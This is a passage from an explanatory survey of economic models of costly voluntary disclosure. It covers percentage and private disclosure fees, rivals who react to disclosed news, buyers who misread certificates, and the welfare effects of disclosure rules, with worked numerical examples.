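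Ali and colleagues also consider a refinement that gives senders a tiny reward for telling the whole truth. In the monopoly case, it rules out equilibria in which some customers are priced out, but almost any division of the gains is still possible. They reach a similar conclusion about genetic tests when there is a single insurer. If people can show their results, they could end up close to the best outcome any disclosure rule could give them, or in an equilibrium where they must reveal everything and would be better off if disclosure were illegal.

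## Fees that depend on the score or that only the seller knows

So far, every seller has faced the same disclosure fee, and buyers have known the amount. Suppose instead that the inspector charges a percentage of the certified score. At 40 percent, the owner of a machine that scored 100 pays 40 and keeps 60, while the owner of one that scored 5 pays 2 and keeps 3.

If every owner is silent at first, buyers pay 50, and owners certify if 60 percent of their score is at least 50, which means a score of 83.3 or more. The remaining machines average 41.7, so owners with scores above 69.4 certify next, and the price drops to 34.7. Each round cuts the price by a sixth, so it falls toward zero and all owners disclose, although the fees average 20 per seller. A flat fee of only 1 would have kept every score below 2 hidden.

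In general, let the fee be a share θ of the score. Sellers stay silent if (1 − θ)s is less than p₀, so with evenly spread scores the silent machines average

p₀/(2(1 − θ)).

When θ is below one half, this average is less than p₀ for any positive starting price p₀, so unraveling is complete. When θ is above one half, even the owner of a perfect machine would keep less than 50 after paying for certification. If buyers pay 50 for uncertified machines, nobody certifies, and 50 is then the average value of uncertified machines. When θ is exactly one half, every threshold is an equilibrium.

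A percentage fee never exceeds the score, so an owner always keeps something by certifying. A flat fee of 10 is more than the worst machines are worth, and those machines give the silent group a floor. If the inspector charges a flat amount a plus a share θ, the threshold in the standard example is

τ = a/(½ − θ).

When the flat part of the fee is 10, adding 10 percent of the score raises the threshold from 20 to 25, and adding 30 percent raises it to 50. Without the flat part, neither percentage would raise the threshold.

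This depends on scores going down to zero. If they run from 25 to 75 and the fee is 10 percent, the owner of the worst machine would pay 2.5 to prove what buyers would assume anyway, so the fee acts partly like a flat one. The threshold is 31.25, and an eighth of owners stay silent.

### The same arithmetic in the market for lemons

Bertomeu and colleagues point out that a percentage fee makes the disclosure game equivalent to Akerlof's market for lemons. That market has no certificates, and an owner who finds the going price too low keeps the machine. Suppose a machine worth s to buyers is worth only 0.6s to its owner. An owner who keeps it gets 0.6s, the same as a seller who certifies and pays a 40 percent fee. An owner who sells it unseen gets the going price, as a seller who stays silent does in the disclosure game.

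The rounds are therefore the same. At a price of 50, owners with scores above 83.3 keep their machines, buyers lower their offer to 41.7, and the market shrinks until nobody trades. This collapse corresponds to full disclosure in the market with the inspector. The average loss is 20 per machine in both markets, paid to the inspector under full disclosure and lost as missed gains when trade collapses. If machines were worth only 40 percent as much to owners as to buyers, all owners would sell at 50, just as all would stay silent under a 60 percent fee.

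### When good news attracts rivals

Smith mentions a common criticism of the flat-fee model, which is that the cost of disclosure should depend on what the seller discloses. If each extra point of score adds less than a point to the cost, better sellers still gain more from disclosing, and there is still a single threshold. This pattern breaks when the cost rises faster than the score, which can happen when the disclosure provokes a rival.

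Alfred Wagenhofer analyzed such a case in 1990, and *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates the model and adds a flat fee. A company decides whether to publish its value to investors, but a rival also sees what it publishes. If the rival believes the value is above a certain level, it takes an action that harms the company, such as entering its market.

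Suppose that company values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, publishing is free, and the rival enters if it puts the value at 50 or more. Entry costs the company 40. In one equilibrium, investors pay about 38 for a silent company, and companies behave as follows:

| Company's value | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 38 | Silent | Silence brings 38 |
| 38 to 50 | Discloses | The value is too low to attract the rival |
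| 50 to 78 | Silent | Disclosure would leave less than 38 after entry |
| Above 78 | Discloses | More than 38 remains even after entry |

A company worth 60 would be left with 20 if it published, so it stays silent and accepts 38. Silence keeps the rival out only because the worst companies are silent too. If only good companies stayed silent, the rival would take silence as a reason to enter.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here, and Suijs reports that it always is in Wagenhofer's model. In this example it is the only equilibrium if entry costs the company less than about 35. When entry does more harm, even companies with the best news can stay silent. If the rival enters at 60 and its entry costs the company 60, there is an equilibrium in which only companies worth between 49 and 60 disclose. Smith's lecture notes describe Wagenhofer's result in terms of this kind of equilibrium,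 where firms disclose only moderate values.

Adding any flat fee to the threat of entry rules out full disclosure. With that threat, a much smaller fee can also silence every company than would be needed without it. Suppose the rival enters if investors value a company at 55 or more, entry costs the company 45, and publishing costs 10. If all companies are silent, investors value each at 50 and the rival stays out. A company worth just under 55 would keep less than 45 by publishing, and a company worth 100 would keep 45. No company can keep more than that by publishing, so all stay silent. Without a rival, the fee would have to reach 50 to silence them all.

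Suijs also finds an equilibrium that neither friction produces by itself, in which only mediocre news stays hidden. Suppose the rival enters if it estimates a company's value at 20 or more, entry harms the company by 50, and the disclosure fee is 10. Companies worth between 20 and 40 stay silent, and the rival enters against them because it estimates their value at 30. Companies worth less than 20 pay the fee to prove that entry isn't worthwhile, and so avoid the harm of 50.

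All of this assumes that good news for the company is also good news for the rival. Smith contrasts news of demand for a common product, which encourages rivals, with news that the company has cut its own production costs, which discourages them. Disclosing lower costs pleases investors and holds back rivals, so unraveling goes ahead. Disclosure also depends on the rival's existing beliefs and the cost of entry. In a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, as Smith summarizes it, a rival that is optimistic or can enter cheaply will probably enter whatever the company does, so the company has little to protect and discloses. Silence appears when the rival is pessimistic or entry is expensive, because the rival's decision then depends on what the company reveals.

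Firms can also withhold high values even when no rival would respond to disclosure. In Suijs (2001), *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing*, two firms compete for one investor's money, and each knows its own return but not whether the other's is higher. A firm that publishes its return may show the investor that it is the weaker of the two. If returns in the industry are high, the investor will put money into the industry anyway, so a firm has little reason to take that risk. If they are low, staying silent makes the investor more likely to choose an outside project. In one equilibrium, firms publish low returns and withhold high ones.

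### Fees that only the seller knows

Outsiders may not know how much a disclosure would help a seller's rival, or how many days a manager would spend preparing it. In the general model of Bertomeu and colleagues, each seller has a private fee as well as a private score. Buyers know how fees and scores vary across sellers but not any one seller's fee, and a seller who stays silent cannot prove what its fee is.

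Sellers still disclose when s − c is at least p₀, so a seller with fee c has the threshold p₀ + c. There is still only one non-disclosure price, because buyers cannot tell silent sellers apart, but there are now as many thresholds as there are fees. The price satisfies

p₀ = E[s | s < p₀ + c],

where the average runs over both scores and fees.

With scores spread evenly from 0 and fees independent of scores, this has a simple solution. Sellers with fee c hide scores from 0 to p₀ + c. Adding up s − p₀ over that range gives (c² − p₀²)/2, and in equilibrium these amounts must average zero across fees, because buyers neither overpay nor underpay on average. Hence

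p₀ = √E[c²],

provided that every threshold is below 100. Bird (2018), in *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs*, obtains the same formula.

Suppose that half of owners can certify for nothing and half must pay 20. If buyers knew each owner's fee, owners with free certificates would disclose every score, and those who face the fee would have a threshold of 40. When buyers don't know, the price of a machine with no disclosed score, p₀, is √200, or about 14, and the thresholds are 14 and 34. Owners with free certificates can now hide low scores because buyers can't tell them from owners who face the fee. Owners who face the fee get less for an undisclosed machine than they would if buyers knew about the fee, so more of them disclose. Bird proves that private fees always have this effect, with low-cost sellers disclosing less and high-cost sellers disclosing more.

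A machine that scored 15 may now come with a certificate while one that scored 33 does not. This can't happen with a flat fee, yet companies do publish a good deal of bad news. Some sellers may even have a negative fee, for example because they expect a lawsuit if they don't disclose, and they disclose scores below p₀. A seller legally required to disclose effectively has a fee of minus infinity.

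Uncertainty about fees also reduces total disclosure in the example, where 24 percent of owners stay silent, compared with 20 percent if everyone paid the average fee of 10. Bertomeu and colleagues find the same effect when fees follow a normal distribution, as long as the average fee is low or the spread of fees is already wide. In other cases, uncertainty can raise or lower disclosure.

### A fee and missing scores together

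The earlier models are special cases that differ only in how fees vary. If every seller has a fee of zero, the result is unraveling. If every seller has the same positive fee, the result is the model of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. In Dye's model, sellers who have no score are treated as having an infinite fee, and the rest have a fee of zero. The chance of an infinite fee may also depend on the machine's value, for example if owners of poor machines are less likely to have had them inspected.

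Real markets can easily have both frictions. Suppose that one owner in five has no score and the rest must pay 10 to certify. Out of every 100 owners, 20 have no score and machines that average 50, and 0.8τ have a score below the threshold and machines that average τ/2. The non-disclosure price is τ − 10, so

τ − 10 = (20 × 50 + 0.8τ × τ/2)/(20 + 0.8τ).

This reduces to τ² + 30τ = 3,000, which gives a threshold of about 41.8 and a price of 31.8. About 47 of the 100 owners certify.

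In symbols, with λ for the share of owners who have no score and μ for the average score, the condition of Bertomeu and colleagues becomes

λ(μ − p₀) = (1 − λ)(G(τ) − cF(τ)).

The two sides have the same meaning as they did without a fee, and each comes to about 3.6 per owner in the market.

The fee raises the threshold by only about half as much as it would if every owner had a score, because the price of a machine whose owner stays silent barely rises, from 30.9 to 31.8. The owners who stop disclosing because of the fee have machines that score between 31 and 42, not much better than the silent average, and the 20 owners without a score already account for much of that average. The second round of silence that normally follows a fee increase, as the higher price leads more owners to stay silent, is therefore very small.

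### Full disclosure despite positive fees

Bertomeu and colleagues show in Proposition 3.1 that, when fees are private and the lowest possible score is zero, full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if no seller's fee exceeds that seller's score. The condition is necessary because, as with a flat fee, no seller pays more than a machine is worth to prove its value. It is sufficient because, if buyers assume that an uncertified machine has a score of zero, a seller whose fee is no higher than the score does at least as well by disclosing as by staying silent.

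A flat fee fails this test whenever some machines are worth less than the fee. Any market in which some owners have no score also fails it. A percentage fee passes, even at 60 percent, so the market with that fee has two equilibria. In one, nobody certifies and every owner gets 50. In the other, everybody certifies because buyers would offer nothing for an uncertified machine, and owners keep 20 on average after the fee.

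The second equilibrium would not survive a small mistake by buyers. If they offered 1 for an uncertified machine, owners with scores below 2.5 would accept, and their machines would be worth 1.25 on average. Competing buyers would then raise the offer, and more owners would stop certifying, until the price reached 50. At a fee of 40 percent, an offer of 1 would attract machines worth only 0.83 on average and would fall back to zero. The neologism test described earlier also rejects full disclosure at 60 percent. Full disclosure can therefore be possible under Proposition 3.1 without being the outcome to expect.

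Proposition 3.2 removes the condition on fees. It generalizes the earlier flat-fee outcome in which owners of poor machines reveal their scores by publicly spending money on something that proves nothing. A seller whose fee c is no more than the score s buys the certificate, and any other seller visibly spends exactly s. Spending without a certificate again leaves the seller with nothing, so sellers who can certify at a profit prefer to, and the others have no better option. Buyers learn every score without knowing anyone's fee.

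The proof is correct, but the outcome is hard to believe. It wastes a lot of money when some owners have no score, because each of them would have to spend 50. If one owner in five has no score and the fee is 10 for the rest, spending comes to 17.6 per owner, compared with 4.7 in the ordinary equilibrium, where the threshold is 41.8. No owner is better off than in the ordinary equilibrium, and every owner who would have stayed silent there is worse off.

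The arrangement also works only if each dollar of visible spending costs the seller exactly a dollar. Suppose the firm selling the useless inspections secretly returns 5 percent of the price. An owner of a worthless machine could then appear to spend 100, sell the machine for 100 and keep 5. Every owner of a poor machine would want to do the same, and buyers could no longer infer anything from the spending. If the spending instead involved a little trouble beyond its price, owners would be worse off for spending and would stop. Proposition 3.2 is best read as showing only that a disclosure fee does not logically guarantee silence, since it is a weak prediction of what sellers would do.

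### Sellers who disclose more than once

A private fee has another effect when the same seller returns to the market, because disclosing today may reveal that the fee is low. Suppose an owner sells one machine this year and another next year, and the fee to certify each is the same, either 0 or 20. If buyers conclude this year that the fee is 0, they will pay nothing for an uncertified machine next year, whereas they will pay 20 if they believe the fee is 20.

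An owner therefore benefits from a reputation for paying high fees. Before next year's score is known, an owner whose certificates are actually free expects to gain 2 if buyers think he pays 20 instead of 0, and an owner who actually pays 20 expects to gain 6. Both have a reason to disclose less this year. Bird proves that repetition reduces disclosure when the manager who decides what to publish, rather than the investors, bears the cost.

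The result can reverse when the cost comes out of the company's value. Investors then pay more for a company that they expect to spend little on disclosure, so managers may publish even mediocre profits to make its costs look low. In Bird's two-period model, a company's disclosure cost is private and is the same in both periods, and the manager cares about both today's share price and the company's later value. Disclosing still makes later silence look worse and in practice commits the company to keep disclosing, but that commitment costs little for a company whose disclosure costs really are low.

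Under some conditions the attempt to look cheap sets off unraveling of a new kind. Investors assume that a silent company has the highest possible cost, so even companies with the worst profits disclose in the first period. Measure costs as fractions of the range over which profits are evenly spread, and let C be the highest possible cost. Bird shows that full disclosure in the first period is the equilibrium if and only if the weight δ that the manager puts on later value satisfies

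δ ≤ 1 − 2C − (2/C)(E[c] − E[c²]).

If one company in ten has a cost of 0.1 and the rest have none, the right side is 0.62, so the manager must value a dollar of later value at no more than 62 cents today. Investors in the model do not discount the future, so full disclosure by every company requires managers to be less patient than investors. It also requires a known final period, in which a company can no longer gain from a reputation for staying silent.

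When managers are as patient as investors, and under additional restrictions on how costs vary, Bird finds that repetition leads companies with costs below a cut-off to disclose more in the first period than they would in a single sale, and companies with costs above it to disclose less. A high-cost company that discloses early will probably have to pay again, and investors will learn in the second period how much the first disclosure cost.

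An earlier model by Eti Einhorn and Amir Ziv, which Bird uses for comparison, has only the discouraging effect. In that model, the cost of disclosure is public, but investors are unsure how often a company has information to disclose. A company that discloses today looks better informed, so investors will judge its silence more harshly tomorrow. Disclosing doesn't also earn it a reputation for low costs, since investors already know the cost. The prospect of future sales therefore leads it to disclose less.

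## What happens when buyers read the score with error

So far, we have assumed that buyers who see a certificate learn the exact score. But an inspection report may be long and technical, and the owner cannot be sure what buyers will conclude from it. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, Bertomeu and colleagues quote a 2009 filing in which the company Emdeon warned that it could not predict how investors would react to its financial statements.

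In this model, the seller knows the value exactly and decides whether to pay the disclosure fee. Buyers then see the value plus a random error that the seller cannot foresee. They know that errors happen and allow for them when they set a price. Adding this error overturns two earlier results. A positive fee no longer guarantees that some sellers stay silent, and a higher fee can go together with more disclosure. The first reversal is much more robust than the second.

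### How misreading helps the weakest discloser

In the standard example, a fee of 10 gives a threshold of 20. Now suppose buyers misread certificates by up to 10 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, and still expect owners with scores of 20 or more to certify.

When a machine's true score is 20, buyers get a reading between 10 and 30. If the reading is 24, the true score could be anywhere from 14 to 34. But buyers know that owners with scores below 20 don't pay for a certificate, so they narrow the range to between 20 and 34 and pay the midpoint, 27. If the reading is 10, the score can only be 20, so they pay 20, and if it is 30, they pay 30. On average the owner gets 25, which is 5 more than the machine is worth, because a high reading raises the price but a low one can't push it below 20.

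After the fee, this owner keeps 15 on average, compared with 10 from staying silent. Owners with lower scores therefore want to certify too, and the threshold falls until

τ + 5 − τ/2 = 10,

which gives τ = 10. The owner of a machine that scored 10 expects to sell it for 15 with a certificate and keeps 5, which is also the price of an uncertified machine.

If the fee is below 5, no threshold satisfies the condition and everyone certifies. With a fee of 4, even the owner of a worthless machine gains by certifying, because it then sells for 5 on average. Buyers don't lose money overall, because they underpay for the best machines. They know that no score is above 100, so a machine that scored 100 sells for 95 on average.

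An inaccurate test does not have this effect if both sides can read its result exactly. Suppose the inspector makes mistakes but writes a clear report. The score is then the best estimate of the machine's value given that report, and buyers who see a score of 20 pay 20. Buyers don't confuse the weakest discloser with a better one, so the threshold stays at 20 if the spread of scores is the same. *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso, studies imprecision in the measurement itself when a manager can claim to have no information. It finds that the best reporting system is coarse about the worst news it reports if and only if the firm faces penalties for silence or a cost of disclosure.

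### Why the gain is large at both ends

Let B(τ) be what a seller at the threshold gains by disclosing, before paying the fee:

B(τ) = E[P | s = τ] − E[s | s < τ],

where P is the price buyers pay after reading the certificate. In equilibrium B(τ) = c. If buyers read perfectly, P equals τ for this seller and B is the threshold gap.

Bertomeu and colleagues assume that values and errors are both normally distributed. The table shows the gain at different thresholds when scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, as in the earlier market, and errors also have a standard deviation of 10.

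| Threshold | Expected price for the weakest discloser | Non-disclosure price | Gain, B(τ) | Gain without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.6 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 41.6 | 26.3 | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| 43 | 50.6 | 37.1 | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 56.0 | 42.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 64.4 | 47.1 | 17.3 | 12.9 |

When buyers expect nearly everyone to certify, they suspect that a very low reading is partly a mistake. Here errors vary as much as scores do, so buyers value a machine about halfway between its score and the average, and one that scored 20 sells for nearly 36. If its seller stayed silent, buyers would know that it scored below 20. At high thresholds the gain from certifying is large because a certificate shows that the score is at least the threshold, while most machines are uncertified and sell for close to the overall average.

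In symbols, let σ be the standard deviation of scores, ω the standard deviation of errors, and

a = σ²/(σ² + ω²),

the weight that buyers put on a reading when they expect everyone to disclose. It is one half in this market. Far below the mean, lowering the threshold by a point takes only about a points off the expected price of the weakest certified machine, but almost a full point off the non-disclosure price, so the gain grows by about 1 − a. Far above the mean, raising the threshold by a point adds almost a full point to the first price and almost nothing to the second.

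Bertomeu and colleagues prove that the expected price is convex in the threshold and that the non-disclosure price is concave. Their difference is therefore U-shaped, with a single minimum, whose value they call c₀.

### One fee, two thresholds

Their Proposition 1 follows from comparing the fee with this curve:

- If the fee is below c₀, everyone discloses, and this is the only equilibrium.
- If the fee equals c₀, there is one equilibrium, with a threshold below the average score.
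- If the fee is above c₀, there are exactly two equilibria, each with its own threshold. As the fee rises, the upper threshold rises without limit and the lower one falls without limit.

In the machine market, c₀ is about 13.5. Every owner pays a fee of 10, which is one standard deviation of both scores and errors. If buyers read certificates perfectly, the same fee would keep 68 percent of owners from disclosing. At a fee of 13.5 the threshold is about 43.5, so the share of owners who disclose drops from 100 percent to about 75 percent. Higher fees give the following results.

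| Fee | Lower threshold | Share disclosing | Upper threshold | Share disclosing | Share disclosing without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 37 | 91% | 50 | 50% | 12% |
| 15 | 31 | 97% | 54 | 33% | 9% |
| 20 | 16 | over 99.9% | 65 | 7% | 3% |

A higher fee reduces disclosure at the upper threshold, as in the model without errors, but increases it at the lower one. The threshold again changes by 1/B′(τ) for each point added to the fee, and B′ is negative on the left side of the U, so the lower threshold falls as the fee rises. The seller at the threshold will pay a higher fee only if disclosing brings a larger gain. On that side, the gain grows only if buyers expect worse machines from silent sellers, which happens only if the silent group shrinks to the very worst machines.

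More error raises c₀, but not without limit. If errors were so large that readings were useless, a certificate would reveal only that its owner had paid for it. The gain would then be the difference between the average score above the threshold and the average score below it. This difference is smallest when the threshold is at the mean, where it equals

4σ/√(2π) ≈ 1.6σ.

In the machine market, scores above 50 average 58 and scores below 50 average 42, so at any fee below 16 all owners would pay for a certificate that nobody could read. The value of c₀ also rises with the spread of scores, but never exceeds about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the errors.

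### More error and more spread

When the fee is above c₀, greater error makes it harder for buyers to tell the weakest discloser from better ones, which raises the gain from disclosing at any given threshold. Each of the two thresholds must then move to bring the gain back down to the fee. The upper threshold falls, which increases disclosure, and the lower one rises, which reduces it.

The spread of scores has less regular effects. At the upper threshold, a wider spread increases disclosure if that threshold is above the average score or if scores vary less than errors do. At the lower threshold, a wider spread reduces disclosure as long as scores vary less than errors do, but disclosure approaches 100 percent again when the spread becomes very large.

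Bertomeu and colleagues think the two thresholds could explain why studies of companies have found no consistent link between disclosure and its cost, since some markets might be at the lower threshold and others at the upper one. They propose testing whether a higher fee and greater error push disclosure in opposite directions. This should happen at either threshold, so the test does not require knowing which one a market is at. Error is hard to measure, but they suggest using the length and complexity of a company's filings, or how much analysts disagree after a disclosure.

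Reading errors also help to show whether fees or missing scores cause sellers' silence. If disclosure is free but some sellers have no score, there is only one threshold, and greater error always increases disclosure. In this case, a wider spread of scores reduces disclosure when buyers read with error but has no effect when they read perfectly. If there is a fee instead, a wider spread usually increases disclosure at the upper threshold.

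### How much of the result survives

Proposition 1 depends on restricting what buyers believe. When scores have no lower limit, full disclosure would be an equilibrium at any fee if buyers could assume that a silent seller's score was infinitely bad. Bertomeu and colleagues therefore count full disclosure as an equilibrium only if the seller at the threshold would want to disclose no matter which threshold buyers expected. Without this restriction, there would be three equilibria at every fee above c₀.

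They apply the same kind of restriction to the case where no owner certifies. Without it, a buyer who saw an unexpected certificate could dismiss even a reading of 90 as an error and assume that the machine was worthless. Owners would then have no reason to certify at any fee. A buyer who reads scores perfectly could not hold that belief. The claim that full disclosure is the only equilibrium below c₀ therefore needs the restriction, but the belief it excludes is hard to defend.

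The larger difficulty is that a market would be unlikely to stay at the lower threshold, which is 31 when the fee is 15. If buyers expected a threshold of 35, an owner at 35 would gain only 14.2 by certifying, less than the fee, so owners just above 35 would stay silent. Buyers would then expect a higher threshold, and it would keep rising until it reached 54. If buyers expected a threshold of 30, an owner at 30 would gain 15.3, more than the fee, so owners just below 30 would certify and the threshold would keep falling. The lower threshold is therefore unstable, like the middle equilibrium in the earlier example with two groups of sellers, where a higher fee also increased disclosure.

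Bertomeu and colleagues do not claim to know which equilibrium a market would reach. Sellers again prefer the equilibrium with less disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues point out in favor of the lower threshold that many theories of communication select equilibria with more disclosure, but that argument supports full disclosure at least as well.

Full disclosure is also more stable if scores cannot fall below zero. Suppose the fee is 15 and everyone certifies. The owner of a worthless machine expects to sell it for about 25 and keeps 10 after the fee. Without certification the machine would sell for nothing, and even if buyers mistakenly offered 5, the owner would still certify. Raising the fee from 15 to 20 would not change anyone's decision. If the fee passed about 25, only the upper threshold would remain. Reading errors can therefore plausibly lead nearly everyone to pay a substantial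 fee, but they are much less likely to make disclosure rise with the fee.

The effect of very small errors also depends on whether scores have a lower limit. In the unbounded model, the lower threshold exists however small the errors are, and disclosure there approaches 100 percent as the errors approach zero. With errors of 1 point and a fee of 10, the lower threshold is a score of about −950, which is 100 standard deviations below the mean. If scores cannot go below zero, the equilibrium at the lower threshold disappears, each fee has only one outcome, and small errors have small effects. Everyone discloses if the fee is below about 1.1, and at higher fees there is a single threshold that rises with the fee.

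Bertomeu and colleagues also show more generally that, when values have both a lower and an upper limit, everyone discloses if the fee is below some positive level and nobody discloses if it is above some higher level. Between those levels, there may be several thresholds, or only one as in the example with evenly spread scores.

The second threshold disappears even more easily when some sellers have no score. When scores and errors vary equally, Bertomeu and colleagues calculate that there is only one equilibrium at each fee once more than about 0.4 percent of sellers cannot disclose. Disclosure still remains high. If 1 percent of sellers have no score and the fee is 10, only about 4 percent of the others stay silent.

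### Other models of distorted disclosure

In *Broken Telephone Communication* (2025), Eti Einhorn reaches a simpler conclusion about errors. The paper considers companies whose information reaches investors through an intermediary, such as an auditor, appraiser or actuary, who distorts it. Einhorn finds that companies disclose more through an intermediary than they would directly, and that they disclose more when the distortion is greater. Investors therefore receive more information, but of lower quality.

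According to Bertomeu and colleagues, Einhorn's model can also produce full disclosure despite a cost. Greater error always encourages disclosure in Einhorn's model, but in theirs it discourages disclosure at the lower threshold. Since a market is unlikely to stay at that threshold, Einhorn's prediction is safer.

Marinovic and Sridhar (2015), in *Discretionary disclosures using a certifier*, study a firm that can disclose credibly only through a certifier, whose assessment contains errors. The firm decides whether to hire the certifier either before or after seeing the assessment. They find that more precise disclosure can make the firm less likely to disclose when the certifier chooses its fee.

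Bertomeu and colleagues object to how Marinovic and Sridhar calculate the price a firm can expect. Marinovic and Sridhar replace the exact average over possible errors with an approximation that they acknowledge is valid only when errors are extremely large. The approximation is built around a single reading but applied to all readings, and it becomes less accurate for extreme values, where the lower threshold can lie. With the exact calculation, full disclosure is possible at a positive fee, and partial disclosure usually has two thresholds. Bertomeu and colleagues report that the approximate and exact results still differ when errors grow without limit, the case the approximation was meant for.

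In a 2007 model by Jeroen Suijs, uncertainty about how investors will react can keep a firm silent even when nothing else would prevent full disclosure. The amount investors put into the firm does not rise in proportion to the news, so silence can protect the firm against a bad reaction. But in the machine market, the owner cares only about the average price, and misreading raises that average for the weakest machine with a certificate.

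## Who gains and who loses from costly disclosure

### Sellers pay for it

If a certificate does nothing but move prices, the average price still equals the average score, so sellers as a group lose exactly what they pay in fees. Before learning the score, a seller can expect to keep

μ − c × Pr(s ≥ τ),

where μ is the average score and Pr(s ≥ τ) is the probability of disclosing. In the standard example the threshold is 2c, so a share 1 − c/50 of owners pay the fee, and the average loss is c(1 − c/50).

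| Fee | Share disclosing | Average loss | Average left to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 42 |
| 25 | 50% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 20% | 8 | 42 |
| 50 | 0% | 0 | 50 |

When the fee rises by one point, owners who still certify pay one point more, but two in every hundred owners stop paying. At a fee of 10, averaged over all owners, the increase costs those who still certify 0.8 and saves those who stop 0.2. At a fee of 25, both amounts are 0.5, so the loss peaks there. Above 25, owners as a group gain from a higher fee.

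Fees of 10 and 40 cost sellers the same on average but favor different sellers. The owner of a machine that scored 15 gets 10 at the lower fee and 40 at the higher one. The owner of a perfect machine keeps 90 after paying the lower fee and 60 after paying the higher one.

Society may lose less than sellers do, because part of the fee can be the tester's profit. If certifying a machine takes 2 in labor and materials and the fee is 10, the average loss is 8 for sellers but 1.6 for society.

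Sellers can also lose more than the fees. In Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), *Disclosing to informed traders*, investors have private information, and a company that stays silent because disclosure is costly sells, on average, for less than it is worth. Investors know that its value lies below the disclosure threshold, which limits their possible losses from betting against the shares but not from holding them. They therefore lower the price more in response to heavy selling than they raise it in response to heavy buying.

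### Why sellers cannot agree to stay silent

If nobody could certify, every machine would sell for 50 and owners would pay no fees. When certificates are available for a fee of 10, an owner who doesn't yet know their machine's score expects to keep 42, and so would vote to ban certificates. Even after learning the scores, 60 percent of owners would vote for a ban, because those whose machines score below 60 keep less than 50 when certificates are available.

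Owners would not all keep a promise to stay silent. Suppose they all made that promise, and buyers believed it and paid 50 for each machine. The owner of a machine that scored 90 could disclose the score, pay the fee and keep 80. Every owner with a score above 60 would also gain by disclosing. Once they did, buyers would pay less for the remaining machines, so more owners would disclose, until the threshold fell to 20. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 40 to keep the owner of a perfect machine silent.

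The inability to commit can cause losses even when disclosure is free. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, study an agent who picks a project in secret and may later receive proof of how it turned out. The agent's reward equals the outcome an observer expects. One project yields 4 for certain, while the other yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, or 3 on average.

If the observer expects the safe project, an agent who stays silent gets 4. The agent can then do better by taking the gamble, showing a 6 and hiding a 0, which yields 4.5 on average if the chance of receiving proof is even. The observer therefore expects the gamble, and the agent takes it and gets 3 on average. An agent who could commit to the safe project would get 4. A promise never to disclose anything would remove the reason to gamble, and an agent who also cared even slightly about the actual outcome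 would then choose the safe project. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that in problems of this kind the agent can lose up to about half of the best attainable payoff.

### Jovanovic's case against disclosure

Jovanovic concludes that a free market produces too much disclosure. This is easiest to see when each consumer buys one unit whatever the certificate shows. Any real cost of certifying is then waste, so the best amount of disclosure is none.

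Xue (2019) explains in *Essays on mandatory disclosure and enforcement* that sellers disclose too much because they ignore the harm to those who stay silent. In the standard example, with 100 owners and a fee of 10, the owner who scored between 20 and 21 keeps about 10.5 whether or not they certify. But if that owner stops certifying, the price of an uncertified machine rises from 10 to 10.5, so each of the 20 owners who were already silent gains 0.5. Together they gain 10, the entire saved fee.

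Jovanovic's remedy is a government subsidy for sales made without disclosure. Paying b to anyone who sells an uncertified machine raises the threshold from 2c to 2(c + b). With a fee of 10, a subsidy of 40 stops all certification, and if the government funds the subsidy with a tax of 40 on every owner, each ends up with 50. A tax of 40 on certificates would also leave each owner with 50, and nobody would pay the tax because nobody would certify.

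Jovanovic found no support for mandatory disclosure. In the machine market, a law that made everyone certify would leave owners with 40 on average instead of 42. But Xue, Jeremy Bertomeu and Igor Vaysman find that a law requiring disclosure of only bad news can reduce the waste. Such a law takes the worst sellers out of the silent group, which raises the non-disclosure price and gives sellers with middling scores less reason to certify.

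Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and the fee is 10. Without a law, the threshold is about 27 and 87 percent of owners certify. The law that reduces spending on certificates the most requires owners who scored below about 36 to certify. Under this law, the price of an uncertified machine rises from 17 to 47, owners with scores between 36 and 57 don't certify, and 61 percent of owners pay the fee. Average spending per owner falls from 8.7 to 6.1.

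The law saves money here because the owners who stay silent are now in the crowded middle of the distribution instead of the thinly populated lower tail. If scores are evenly spread, such a law forces as many owners to certify as it frees from certifying, so it saves nothing. The law also hurts the owners of the worst machines, some of whom must pay 10 to prove that a machine is worth 5. Xue assumes that the government cannot forbid voluntary disclosure, because sellers would find other ways to prove their quality. If regulators banned credit ratings, for example, a company could announce that an expert investor had bought its debt.

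### When buyers can act on the score

Information benefits society if it changes what buyers do. They may put a machine to a more suitable use, repair it, or buy more of a good product and less of a bad one. Jovanovic thought that disclosure would be excessive even when information has social as well as private value, but later models have produced mixed results.

Celik studies the case in which customers buy more of a better product. In the numerical example given earlier, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and a customer who expects quality θ buys 1 + θ − p units at price p. The threshold that is best for society satisfies

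(3/8) δ(τ)² = c,

where δ(τ) is again the threshold gap, here τ/2. If disclosure costs 0.06, the best threshold is 0.8, but sellers disclose any quality above about 0.21.

When the seller at the threshold discloses, its customers buy more, but customers of the remaining silent sellers buy less because the average quality of those sellers has fallen. The two changes largely cancel, so the net benefit grows only with the square of the gap. The seller considers only the increase in its own profit, which is roughly proportional to the gap and therefore much larger than the net benefit when the gap is small.

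Celik finds that disclosure can be too low if some qualities are so poor that nobody wants them, or if customers think low quality is very likely. In these cases, silence cuts sales severely. Suppose the customer buys θ − 0.5 − p units, and nothing if expected quality is 0.5 or less. Silent sellers sell nothing. A seller who discloses quality θ earns (θ − 0.5)²/4 before the disclosure cost, and the customer gains half that amount. If disclosure costs 0.04, a seller with quality 0.85 stays silent because disclosing would earn only 0.031 before that cost. The sale would be worth 0.046 to the seller and customer together, which is more than the cost.

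A subsidy covering a third of the cost would correct this, because the seller receives only two-thirds of the benefit of disclosure. The threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.83, the best level for society. A law against selling without disclosure would change nothing, because a seller with quality 0.85 already sells nothing and would rather leave the market than pay to disclose.

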